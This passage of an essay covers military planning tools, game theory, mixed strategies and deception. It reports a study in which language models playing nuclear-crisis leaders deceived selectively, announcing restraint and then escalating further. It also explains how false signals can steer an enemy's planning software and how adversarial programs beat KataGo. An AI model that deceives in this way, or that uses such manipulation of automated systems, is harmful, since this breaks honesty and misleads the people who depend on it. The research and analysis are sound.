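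Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what planners would have expected beforehand, giving less weight to uncertain scores. In the simplest version,

revised score = m + (score − m) × t² / (t² + s²),

where m is the average success rate of plans of this kind, t is how much their true chances vary and s is the standard error of the score. Suppose that similar attacks succeed 60% of the time, with a spread of 5 points. A daring plan has a score of 75% with a standard error of 10, and an ordinary plan has a score of 70% with a standard error of 2.5. The revised scores are 63% and 68%, so the ordinary plan moves into first place.

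Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for such a correction would come from. An army may have good records for supply convoys, but it probably doesn't for river crossings against this particular enemy, and a commander who assumes that bold plans rarely work will mark down every bold plan. The staff can make part of the correction without that assumption by running the top-ranked plan through the simulator again with fresh random numbers and using only the new score. This removes the luck of the first run, but any mistake in the simulator will affect the second run too.

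### When the plan with the lower average wins more often

A tool may predict outcomes perfectly and still maximise the wrong quantity. Suppose a force needs to gain at least 10 points to win a campaign. One plan gives a certain gain of 6. Another gives a 30% chance of 12 and otherwise nothing, an average of 3.6. A tool that maximises the average gain will rank the certain plan first, although that plan can never win the campaign and the other has a 30% chance of winning it.

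This is why it can be rational for the weaker side to take risks. A side that expects to lose an orderly battle benefits from anything that makes the result more variable, since it has little to lose from doing even worse. Chamberlain's bayonet charge at Little Round Top fits this pattern. The stronger side benefits from making the result less variable. If a gain of 5 were enough for victory, the certain plan would win every time and the gamble would only add a risk of defeat.

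The argument assumes that every failure to win is equally bad, which is rarely true. The force that gains 6 may survive to defend the capital, while the gamble may destroy the force. Let victory be worth 1, the loss of the force 0, and survival without victory a value v in between. The certain plan is worth v and the gamble is worth 0.3, so the gamble is better only if v is less than 0.3. A general whose career will end without a victory may put v close to zero, while the government and the soldiers may put it much higher. A commander who rejects the cautious plan because "only victory counts" should be sure that the government agrees.

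### The body count in Vietnam

An objective can also be wrong because it replaces what matters with something countable. In the Vietnam War, the US command couldn't judge its progress by the movement of a front line, and one measure it used was the body count, the number of enemy dead.

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and about 64% replied. Jones reports in *Post-War Truth Telling* that 61% of them described the body counts as "often inflated", and 55% considered the kill ratio, another official measure, a misleading way to estimate progress. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes some of the generals' comments. One wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", and another shuddered to think how many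 American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. The survey measured opinion after the event, so it can't show how large the exaggeration was, but it does show that officers had a reason to exaggerate, because higher counts helped them keep their commands.

Officials knew that the figures were too high. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, says that enemy losses seemed to be pushing the enemy towards the point where he would have to negotiate or stop fighting. It accepts that past reports had overstated those losses, but calls the bias "reasonably consistent". A constant bias would leave the trend intact, but a growing one can create a false trend. If units killed 1,000 enemy soldiers in each of two years but reported 1,300 the first year and 1,600 the second, the reports would show an improvement that never happened. Even a perfect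 count would have been a poor guide to victory, because the enemy appeared able to more than replace his losses through infiltration and recruitment.

An article in War on the Rocks disputes the usual account. It argues that General William Westmoreland, the American commander, was cautious about the body count and did not rely on it too heavily, and that the worst inaccuracies arose outside his headquarters. His command collected more than 180 measures, but none described the war well enough. Adding measures to a planning tool may therefore not correct a bad objective. A tool that maximised reported enemy losses would recommend whatever had produced high reports in the past, including operations in areas where officers exaggerated most.

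### The cost of waiting, and of changing plans

Spending longer on a plan may improve it but give the enemy so much time to prepare that the attack is less likely to succeed. Suppose another hour of planning would raise the chance of success by 5 points, a second hour by 3 and a third by 1, while the defenders' digging lowers it by 2 points an hour. The staff should stop after two hours, because the third would lower the chance of success by more than it raised it. If the defenders dug twice as fast, the staff should stop after one. But waiting may help the attacker more than the defender if, for example, a river the attacker has to cross is falling or reinforcements are on their way.

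Kott and colleagues accepted imperfect plans when they designed CADET, a planning tool that worked out the detail of brigade attacks. They cite General George Patton's view that a good plan carried out violently now beats a perfect one next week. For each action in a plan, CADET generates an enemy reaction and a counteraction, and then stops. Looking further ahead made the plans more detailed but no more useful, since nobody could tell whether the enemy would make the predicted moves. The designers accept that this can produce an inferior plan, for example if CADET predicts a reaction that an intelligent enemy would reject as too dangerous.

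Today's tools are seldom too slow, but a tool that runs again after every report can keep finding a new best plan. Suppose that six hours before the attack, the tool moves the bridge plan into first place, 2 points ahead of the ford plan, which is already under way. Switching would take two hours from the battalions' rehearsal, and each hour is worth 1.5 points. The commander should keep the ford plan, because switching would lose 3 points to gain 2. A tool that compares plans as if none had been started will wrongly recommend the switch.

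### Limits that a commander can move

A tool can also reject the best plan because it breaks a constraint that the commander would have been willing to break. Kott and colleagues found that users often dealt with a breach in a way the software could not have accounted for, or looked at the whole plan and decided that the risk was worth taking. Most of the breaches concerned timing, while others involved too few supplies or an attack without the usual advantage in numbers. The designers therefore had CADET complete the plan, highlight the breaches and leave the user to decide what to change, rather than backtrack and search for a plan that obeyed every rule. They add that it should be no surprise if the answer often lies "at constraint boundaries" when both sides are doing everything they can to win.

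In the first version of the river example, there was only enough fuel for 24 hours, which ruled out the 30-hour ford plan. A tool that reports only the bridge plan does not show that six more hours' fuel would allow a plan with 30 fewer casualties. A commander who knows this can ask the division for more fuel, or leave some vehicles behind to make the fuel last.

Constraints differ in who can change them. No one can change the river's depth by giving an order. The division can provide fuel or extend a deadline, and the brigade commander can accept a thinner reserve, but neither has the authority to waive the law of war. If software treats all these constraints alike, it will either reject good plans or offer unlawful ones, treating illegality as a penalty to be weighed against a plan's benefits. Showing that a plan breaches a constraint is also very different from overlooking the breach,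 which happened in the Army War College's Pacific game.

### What a better calculation leaves to the commander

A supporter of planning tools can fairly reply that each of these examples is a calculation, so a tool could do it too. It can search for the smallest regret, mark down uncertain scores, maximise the chance of gaining at least 10, penalise delay and calculate the value of an extra hour of fuel. After these changes, the tool would rank the commander's choice first. The examples are a reason to distrust a particular ranking and repair it, but they don't show that an unaided commander would do better. A commander can also misjudge a river, pursue a bad measure or overrate a favourite plan.

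Correcting the calculation still involves choices that can't be derived from the data. In the helicopter raid example, the ford ranks first by average, the bridge by minimax regret and the raid by maximin. A better river forecast might make the average more trustworthy, but someone must still decide how much risk of disaster to accept for a better chance of success, and how much value to place on a force that survives without winning.

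In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner, describes using language models, including a version of Claude Sonnet inside Maven, for campaign planning at US Forces Japan. The headquarters has military, diplomatic and policy duties that answer to different authorities. The models repeatedly produced tidy accounts of its purpose, but each account neglected some duty to make the rest fit together. The planners finally advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. Denzel concludes that priority is "asserted by an authority" and that nobody can discover it in data.

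Denzel is right that a ranking of aims needs someone with the authority to set it. But Denzel's claim that no weighting scheme can substitute for setting priorities overstates the difference between the two. A commander who tells a tool to count an hour as three casualties has set a priority, and more precisely than most written orders do. Commanders can abuse weights, though, by adjusting them until a favourite plan comes first. Fixing the weights before the tool shows its ranking would make this harder.

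Judgement is also necessary for facts that the model leaves out. Suppose the ford plan leads the bridge plan by 4 points, but the commander thinks there is a 50% chance that the battalion due to cross first is exhausted. If exhaustion would lower the ford plan's chance of success by 10 points, the expected reduction is 5 points, which puts the bridge plan ahead. If the tool has a setting for fatigue, the staff should enter the suspicion and run the comparison again. Otherwise, the commander has to estimate whether the expected reduction is greater than the 4-point lead.

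The tool can make such estimates easier by reporting the point at which its ranking would change. If the ford plan ranks first whenever the chance of fording the river is above 73%, the commander doesn't need to know whether that chance is 78% or 85%. Before lowering that chance, the commander should also check what the forecast already includes. If it allows for the rain that a scout has just reported, lowering the chance again would count the same rain twice.

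## When does it pay to be unpredictable, and can a machine be?

A computed plan may also be the wrong choice because the enemy can predict it. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other side does.

### Two places to attack

An attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

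| | Defender guards the north | Defender guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack north** | 20% | 80% |
| **Attack south** | 60% | 40% |

The defender wants this chance to be as low as possible, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

No single plan is best here. If the attacker is sure to go north, the defender guards the north and the attack succeeds only 20% of the time. The attacker would then do better in the south, at 60%. A defender who expects that will guard the south, which lowers the chance there to 40%, and the attacker would then do better in the north, at 80%. If the defender foresees the plan, the attacker's chance of success is at most 40%. Luttwak's attacker, choosing between a good road and a bad one, can face the same circular reasoning.

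The attacker can escape the circle with a mixed strategy. Let x be the probability of attacking north. The chance of success is then:

- if the defender guards the north: 20x + 60(1 − x) = 60 − 40x
- if the defender guards the south: 80x + 40(1 − x) = 40 + 40x

At x = 1/4 both expressions equal 50%, so the attacker has an even chance whatever the defender does. This holds even if the defender knows the odds, as long as he doesn't know how the draw came out. With any other x, one of the two expressions falls below 50%.

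The defender's best reply is to toss a coin. An attack in the north then succeeds 50% of the time (the average of 20% and 80%), and so does an attack in the south (the average of 60% and 40%). North, south and every mixture of the two do equally well against this defender, so the attacker loses nothing by randomising. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) explains why the options in a player's mixture always do equally well at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. If one option did better than another, the player would gain by choosing it more often.

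Randomising succeeds less often than exploiting a defender's known habit. If he guards the north 70% of the time, always attacking south succeeds 54% of the time and the random mixture only 50%. But if he notices that the attacker always goes south and always guards there, the attacker's success rate falls to 40%.

### What doctrine already assumed

Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, compared American doctrine with the new theory of games. Under the doctrine, a commander was supposed to choose the most promising course of action given everything the enemy was capable of doing. This is close to maximin, which selects the south in the example because its worst case is 40% rather than 20%. Haywood called the doctrine conservative.

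The alternative is to plan around what the enemy intends to do. A commander who thinks the defender will guard the south can attack north, with an 80% chance of success if the estimate is right and 20% if it is wrong. Haywood saw that game theory could measure this risk. If the estimate has a probability q of being right, the attack succeeds with probability 20% + 60% × q. That is higher than the mixture's 50% whenever q is above one half, and reaches 74% when q is 90%.

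Half a century later, Cantwell (2003), an Army lieutenant colonel, took up Haywood's idea in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*. Cantwell defends basing plans on an enemy's capabilities, because these should include whatever the enemy intends to do. The paper repeats Haywood's example of Pearl Harbor, where American strategy failed to allow for Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii. But Cantwell concedes that commanders seldom have enough troops to cover every enemy capability and still concentrate an overwhelming force.

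### The Bismarck Sea and Avranches

Haywood analysed two decisions from the Second World War. In early 1943 the Japanese navy had to carry an invasion force from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. American codebreakers knew the date and destination, but not whether the fleet would sail north or south of the island. Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, sets out the game. Either voyage took three days. On the northern route a storm would hide the fleet for the first day. If the American aircraft were covering the wrong route, they would need a day to move. These facts give the following days of bombing:

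| | Fleet sails north | Fleet sails south |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft cover the north** | 2 | 2 |
| **Aircraft cover the south** | 1 | 3 |

The fleet never does worse by sailing north, so the Americans should expect it there. Bainbridge finds no best American choice by looking only at the American side of the table, since each row adds up to four days. Maximin favours covering the north, which guarantees two days, over covering the south, which guarantees only one. When both go north, neither side can gain by switching, even if it learns what the other has chosen. Game theorists call this a saddle point. Where one exists, a fixed choice is best and there is no need to hide it.

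Both sides did go north, and the Americans sank all the troop transports and half of the escorts. The Japanese still chose the correct route, because both options were bad and the other was worse.

Haywood's other case has no saddle point. By August 1944 General Omar Bradley's forces had broken out of Normandy through a narrow gap at Avranches, near the sea. The German commander, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, could attack westwards to close the gap or withdraw to the east. Bradley could use his reserve to reinforce the gap, send it east to threaten the German retreat, or hold it back for a day. The illustrative numbers below rank the outcomes for the Americans from 6 (best) to 1 (worst).

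| Bradley's reserve | Von Kluge attacks | Von Kluge withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinforces the gap** | Gap holds (3) | Weak pressure on the retreat (2) |
| **Goes east** | Germans cut the gap (1) | Strong pressure on the retreat (5) |
| **Waits a day** | Gap holds and the Germans risk encirclement (6) | Moderate pressure on the retreat (4) |

Waiting is better for Bradley than reinforcing the gap, whether von Kluge attacks or withdraws. The choice between waiting and going east is circular, as before, because Bradley would rather go east if von Kluge withdraws, but von Kluge would rather attack if Bradley goes east. Under maximin, Bradley should wait and von Kluge should withdraw. Bradley did wait. Von Kluge would have preferred to withdraw, but Hitler ordered him to attack. The gap held, and the Allies later trapped a large part of the German force near Falaise.

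Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, re-examined Haywood's history because the public had since learned about Ultra, the intelligence that the Allies obtained by reading enciphered German messages. This mattered to Haywood's argument because a commander who has read the enemy's orders no longer has to plan around what the enemy is capable of doing. Waiting was the maximin choice for Bradley, but it was also his best reply if he knew that an attack was coming, so his decision can't show which kind of reasoning he used. How much warning Ultra gave him is disputed.

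Good intelligence helps in some games but not in others. In the north-south example, an attacker who always knew where a coin-tossing defender had gone would succeed 70% of the time instead of 50%. In the Bismarck Sea, knowing the fleet's route in advance would have gained the Americans nothing if the Japanese chose correctly.

Doctrinal caution also has critics. In *World War II Battles Reconsidered*, Thompson blames excessive risk aversion for the somewhat disappointing Allied victory at Falaise.

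### Putting numbers on Tannenberg

Most battles have no payoff as easy to count as days of bombing. Cantwell proposed a ten-step method for assigning payoffs and tried it on the Tannenberg campaign of 1914, in which a smaller German force faced two Russian armies. Cantwell listed four German and six Russian courses of action, then ranked all 24 combinations by their expected effects, from 24 (best for Germany) down to 1.

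Cantwell removes every plan that another plan beats or equals in all cases, which leaves Germany with two options. It can either attack the northern Russian army while holding off the southern one, or defend along the Vistula river. The computed answer is to attack with probability 7.7% and defend with probability 92.3%. This mixture has a value of 9.46, compared with a guaranteed 9 for always defending.

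These figures are much less exact than they look. Ranks show which outcome is better but not by how much, and a mixed strategy depends on how much, so a staff could agree on every ranking and still not know how often to attack. If the outcome Cantwell scored as 9 were worth only 5, but kept its place in the order, the probability of attacking would rise from 8% to 29%.

The method also eliminates the plan the Germans won with, which was to attack in the south and hold in the north. One victory doesn't prove the ranking wrong, and Cantwell cites historians who credit the success to Russian inaction in the north. But the result does show how much the ranking depends on the staff's estimates. The payoffs also leave out political pressure, which Cantwell says made a retreat to the Vistula very unattractive to Germany. The exercise is probably most useful for making a staff consider each plan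 against each enemy reply.

### How programs learn to bluff

Bluffing follows from arithmetic, though it may look like a human gift. In a simplified poker hand, the pot holds 100 chips, and a player has the winning hand half the time and a hopeless one otherwise. The player may bet another 100, and the opponent may then call or fold. If the player bets only with winning hands, the opponent folds every time, and the player takes an average of 50 chips. If the player also bets with half of the hopeless hands, one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who calls then risks 100 chips for a one-in-three chance of winning 200, and breaks even on average. The player's average rises to 75 whether the opponent calls or folds.

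Many poker programs find such frequencies with counterfactual regret minimisation. In the north-south game, a program might attack north, meet the defenders and score 20. It would have scored 60 in the south, so it adds 40 to a running total of "regret" for not going south. In later rounds it chooses the options with higher totals more often, while a simulated defender learns in the same way. Each may keep changing its choices in response to the other, but their average choices approach the equilibrium mixtures. *PokerSkill* (2026) explains that the method converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and that Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals in 2017, combined it with new calculations during play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Libratus surprised the poker world with overbets, which are bets larger than the pot.

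*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) found that general language models are still well behind programs built for poker. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. It re-raised only with its best opening hands, so an alert opponent could guess what it held. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so a program that did could have exploited this habit and won more. Similarly, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against a random player but loses every round to one who has noticed the pattern. Newer models may do better, and *PokerSkill*, published two months later, reports expert-level play from language models without extra training or a solver.

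Stratego is closer to war. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego by playing itself. Its training rewarded winning and, especially at first, varied play. When the designers reduced the reward for variety too quickly, its play became less varied and often easy to exploit. In a real game, Ataraxos picks its starting arrangement and its moves at random, using probabilities it has calculated.

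The program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned a bonus for each win, while the program did not adapt to him, so the result is good evidence that it was unpredictable as well as strong. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar success in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Its program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

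Machines as well as people can therefore make a headquarters unpredictable. As with Go, the remaining obstacle is the need for a simulator. Sokota and colleagues claim practical use for their method only where someone can build a fast and accurate one.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

A crisis between states has no agreed rules or exact payoffs, so it tests a looser kind of unpredictability. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it.

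Claude Sonnet 4 won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini 3 Flash won 4. Claude was selectively deceptive. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. At higher levels of escalation, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 lost all 4 of its open-ended games, in which its rivals came to predict restraint. But it won 6 of its 8 games with a deadline, where it sometimes escalated suddenly.

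Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. It won least often of the three models, but this isn't evidence against mixed strategies. A mixed strategy varies among options that are equally good against a well-prepared opponent, whereas a merely erratic player will also choose bad ones. Twelve games per model are also too few to rank them reliably, since a player with an even chance in every game would win 8 or more about 19% of the time. All three are also older than the current models.

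Even when losing, no model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. In this respect all of them were entirely predictable, and an opponent who knew this could have ruled out those eight replies in advance.

### People and language models are bad at being random

People seldom randomise well by instinct. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) summarises research showing that in laboratory games, the choices of a whole group often come close to the equilibrium mixture, but individuals depart from it. Tennis players and footballers taking penalties, who face the same choice repeatedly for high stakes, come closer. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) finds that people can learn to randomise through experience, without knowing game theory.

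One common mistake is to be drawn to the biggest prize. In the north-south example, if an attack on an unguarded north succeeded 100% of the time instead of 80%, the defender would have more reason to guard it. The attacker should therefore go north less often, one time in five instead of one in four, which few people would guess.

Foster tested six language models on a related game, in which one player's prize for a certain choice goes up but the correct probability of choosing it stays at one half. When the prize was largest, 96% of the people in an earlier experiment chose it. The models, which included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, chose it 95 to 99.7% of the time when they reasoned before answering. Many of their replies contained the correct mixture but then gave reasons for choosing a single option anyway. One included the words "But since I have to pick one" right after stating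 that the choice should be made by tossing a coin.

Simpler tests show the same weakness. In *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025), models asked to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise answered "0" nearly every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked to flip a coin said heads 85% of the time, and when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of its answers.

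Showing a model its earlier choices creates a different pattern, in which it alternates too often. When Foster asked for a fair mixture of two options and showed the models their earlier choices, five of the six switched options in 80 to 99% of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each option, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12. An enemy who noticed the alternation could predict most of the next choices.

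A random number generator mostly solves this problem. When the models had one and were told the odds, their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less, roughly what chance alone would produce. But when they had to find the odds themselves and could decide whether to use the generator, four of the six remained exploitable, and their opponents could gain about 4 to 14% more than at equilibrium. Gemma 4 used the generator in only 7% of its decisions when the prizes were unequal.

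A headquarters should therefore separate calculating the odds from making the choice. A program designed to solve games can do the first, and a random draw can do the second. In the example, an officer could write down that 1 to 25 means north and 26 to 100 means south, then draw one number at random. Drawing again because the first result looks wrong would bring back the human pattern.

### Tossing a coin over a real attack

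Haywood thought mixed strategies were harder to apply but possibly useful for small units. A convoy that chooses between the same roads every day is a good example, because an enemy can study its habits and no single choice decides the war.

Generals have more reason to hesitate to randomise. In the 1970s the designers of an American air-war model preferred maximin, partly because commanders might abhor assigning aircraft at random and partly because a war in Europe would happen only once. In *On MaxMin and MinMax Strategies in Multi-Stage Games and ATACM*, Anderson, Bracken and colleagues (1976) replied that commanders do try to avoid being predictable, whether or not they choose at random, and that one war contains many decisions. Three raids a day in two areas for 30 days would mean 180 separate assignments. In one of their examples, the best random mix of choices is worth 3.4 points to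 the attacker, while the value of the maximin choice may fall towards 2 once the enemy has seen it repeated.

Maximin can also undervalue flexible aircraft. A plane that can fly several missions leaves the enemy unsure which one to expect, but a comparison of worst cases does not count this advantage.

The objection about playing only once is weaker when success and failure are the only outcomes that matter, because a 50% chance of success is better than a 40% chance even for a single attack. Maximin doesn't guarantee success either, since it offers only the 40% chance. The objection is stronger when the payoffs are casualties or territory, because a plan with a better average may then risk a disaster that the commander would accept a much worse average to avoid.

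Some errors in the payoffs matter more than others. If an attack on a guarded north succeeds only 5% of the time instead of the estimated 20%, the original mixture still guarantees 46%, close to the 48% the correct mixture would guarantee. But if an attack on a guarded south succeeds 65% of the time instead of the estimated 40%, there is no longer a circle. Always attacking south would guarantee 60%, and the original mixture could give ten points less. Before randomising, a staff should check whether plausible changes to the table would create a saddle point.

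The mathematical guarantee also requires two sides with opposed aims. With three or more, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy may still suffer when the others change theirs. Programs can do well without the guarantee. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that Pluribus, which builds on regret minimisation, defeated top players at six-player poker. When aims are not fully opposed, the whole payoff table may be wrong. Cantwell points out that after the Gulf War of 1991 the allies had achieved their objectives, while Iraq's government counted its own survival as a victory. In a nuclear crisis both sides may lose, so each has an interest in convincing the other that it will hold back, and unpredictability makes that harder.

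A random choice is hard to defend to a superior, even when the calculation behind it is sound. Wang and colleagues observe that a poker solver gives precise frequencies but no short reason why it treats two similar hands differently. A colonel whose draw sent the brigade north, into prepared defences, would have to explain an attack that had a 20% chance against the defence it met. The colonel could truthfully answer that either attack had an even chance against a defender who was tossing a coin, and that always choosing the same one would have let the defender reduce that chance to 40% or less. A record of the table, the odds and the draw, made before the attack, would support that answer. If the army punishes the colonel anyway, other commanders will choose whichever plan is easiest to justify, and the enemy can work out which one that is.

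## How is an enemy kept uncertain, and does it work against one that uses AI?

Choosing a plan at random keeps it secret only until the enemy sees the preparations. If a commander randomly chooses to attack in the north and a drone then films the guns moving there, the defender no longer has to guess. To keep the enemy uncertain, commanders therefore also have to hide some preparations and fake others.

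### Confusing the enemy or misleading it

In the early 1980s the American researchers Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig divided military deception into two types. Ambiguity-increasing deception presents the enemy with several plausible plans, so that it hesitates or spreads its forces thinly. Ambiguity-decreasing deception makes the enemy "very certain and very wrong", a phrase quoted in War on the Rocks.

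Suppose a defender has 12 companies and the attacker could cross a river at any of four places. If the defender thinks all four are equally likely and spreads the companies evenly, the attacker meets 3. If the attacker tricks the defender into expecting the attack somewhere else, it may meet none. But if the defender works out the real crossing, the attacker may meet all 12. If s is the chance that the trick works, the attacker meets 12(1 − s) companies on average, which is fewer than 3 only if s is above 75%.

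The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) recommends confusing commanders who are indecisive or avoid risk, and misleading those who are strong-minded and accept it. It describes misleading as harder to plan because the deceiver must know in detail how the enemy gathers and judges information. This advice changes a little if the enemy plans with software. A tool that rates four crossings as equally likely to be used will still rank some deployment first, so confusion may split the enemy's forces but won't stop the tool from recommending a plan.

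### Calais and Normandy

Operation Bodyguard, the Allied deception plan for the 1944 invasion of France, used both types in turn. According to doc.surf's *Military deception*, the plan first suggested landings in Norway, the Balkans and southern France as well as at Calais and in Normandy, and later persuaded the Germans that Calais was the real target.

The Allies knew from intercepted messages and reconnaissance that Hitler and his senior advisers already expected the landings at Calais. That route offered a shorter crossing and better air cover, and it reversed Germany's own 1940 plan for invading England. The Allies therefore only had to strengthen an existing belief, which is generally easier than changing one. They gave General George Patton a largely fictitious army group in south-east England, with dummy landing craft and invented radio traffic. Britain had captured all the German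 agents it knew of in the country and used them to send false reports. Strong German forces stayed near Calais for weeks after the Allies landed in Normandy.

Deceiving the Germans took the Allies considerable effort, time and patience. To avoid pointing at Normandy, they dropped about two tons of bombs on coastal batteries north of Le Havre for every ton on those to the west, where the landings would take place. Bodyguard began in the summer of 1943, and Britain saved its double agents for the invasion because an agent is worthless once the enemy has caught him in a large lie. A deception, such as an invented army group, can also confuse the side that runs it. The U.S. Army tells staffs to isolate the by-products of a deception so that their own commander doesn't mistake them for facts. That precaution matters more now that software collects a headquarters' reports automatically.

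Historians disagree about how much Bodyguard achieved, as Small Wars Journal's *A Bodyguard of Lies* (2025) acknowledges. The method makes its effect hard to judge, because if the Germans already expected Calais, many of their divisions might have stayed there without any deception. According to the Army's manual, the Allies judged the deception successful because intercepts showed German troops still in Norway, but those troops might have stayed anyway.

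Collections of famous cases don't establish how well deception works in general. Whaley (1969) assembled more than 100 cases from wars since 1914 in *Stratagem*, but looked for deception wherever a source reported surprise, which would tend to miss deceptions that surprised nobody. *Military Deception in Focus* took a random sample of 40 battles and found deception in 30 to 53% of operations, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80%. The random sample is a better measure of how often armies try deception, but not of how often it helps.

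### What a US deception plan must contain

The Army's manual requires planners to start from what the enemy should do and work back to what it should see. For a brigade that will cross at the ford and make a feint at the bridge, the main elements would be:

| Element | Meaning | River example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The advantage the commander wants | Fewer guns facing the ford |
| Objective | What the enemy must do or not do, and when | Keep its guns at the bridge until two hours after the crossing starts |
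| Target | The person who can make that decision | The enemy commander who controls the guns |
| Story | What the target should believe | The main attack is coming over the bridge |
| Conduits | The routes by which information reaches the target | Drones, patrols and radio intercepts |
| Observables | What those routes should pick up | Radio traffic and engineers near the bridge |
| Competing observables | Anything that contradicts the story | Scouts measuring the depth of the ford |

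A deception must get the enemy to act as the planners want, as well as to believe the story. If the enemy commander expects an attack at the bridge but moves the guns to the ford to be safe, the deception has failed. Planners must also choose signs that will show whether the enemy has accepted the story, and decide how to end the deception. A tactical deception needs approval from two levels up, which for a brigade usually means the corps. The Marine Corps wants such skills to spread further down, and intends every Marine to be familiar with its own deception doctrine, described in *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024).

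Suppose the ford attack succeeds 80% of the time if the guns stay at the bridge and 40% if they move to the ford, and the guns are equally likely to do either. The attack then has a 60% chance of success. A feint takes troops from the main attack and lowers both figures by 5 points. If q is the chance that the guns stay at the bridge, the attack's chance of success, in percent, is now 75q + 35(1 − q) = 35 + 40q. The feint is worthwhile only if it raises q from 50% to more than 62.5%. Under the Army's rules, the success of an operation can't depend on the success of a deception, so the commander must also be willing to attack if the feint fails and the chance of success is 35%. A planning tool that treats the position of the guns as fixed will count only the five-point loss and rank the feint below the plain attack.

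### Steering an enemy's decision rule

Soviet theorists developed a related idea called reflexive control, which War on the Rocks describes as feeding an adversary premises that lead to choices the attacker wants. This can work even against a careful enemy, because correct reasoning from a false premise leads to a wrong conclusion. If the enemy always reasons in the same way, the attacker can also predict what it will conclude.

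In the north-south game, an attack on the north succeeds 20% of the time if the north is guarded and 80% if it is not. An attack on the south succeeds 40% of the time if the south is guarded and 60% if it is not. The defender should therefore guard the north whenever the chance of a northern attack, x, is above 25%.

Suppose the defender's software puts x, the probability of a northern attack, at 30% and therefore assigns the defenders to the north. It also treats bridging equipment in the south as twice as likely to appear before a southern attack as before a northern one. The attacker parks dummy bridging equipment in the south. The odds of a northern attack fall from 30:70 to 15:70, so x falls to about 18% and the software reassigns the defenders to the south. The attacker then goes north, with an 80% chance of success instead of 20%.

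The software calculates correctly, but it is wrong to double the odds. If the attacker can easily fake the equipment, it may appear before either kind of attack, so seeing it shouldn't change the odds. The defender should give more weight to signs that are hard to fake, such as the arrival of a real brigade. A defender who decides by tossing a coin can't be manipulated, but also gains nothing from genuine intelligence.

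White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, warns that armed forces are moving towards fixed rules of this kind. In a "predict-act" system, software forecasts the enemy's move and acts without a further human decision if its confidence passes a preset threshold. Some air-defence systems already fire in roughly this way. White, deputy director of a US Army War College centre, fears that an enemy could use false signals to trigger actions that benefit it. Proposed remedies include teams that try to fool their own side's software, and surprise checks in which staff reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan by hand. White gives examples but no experimental evidence, though researchers have thoroughly tested a similar weakness in the game of Go.

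### Bad players that beat a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each program, called an adversary, played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

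They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any human. At KataGo's deepest setting, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

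The adversary played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from its games and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time.

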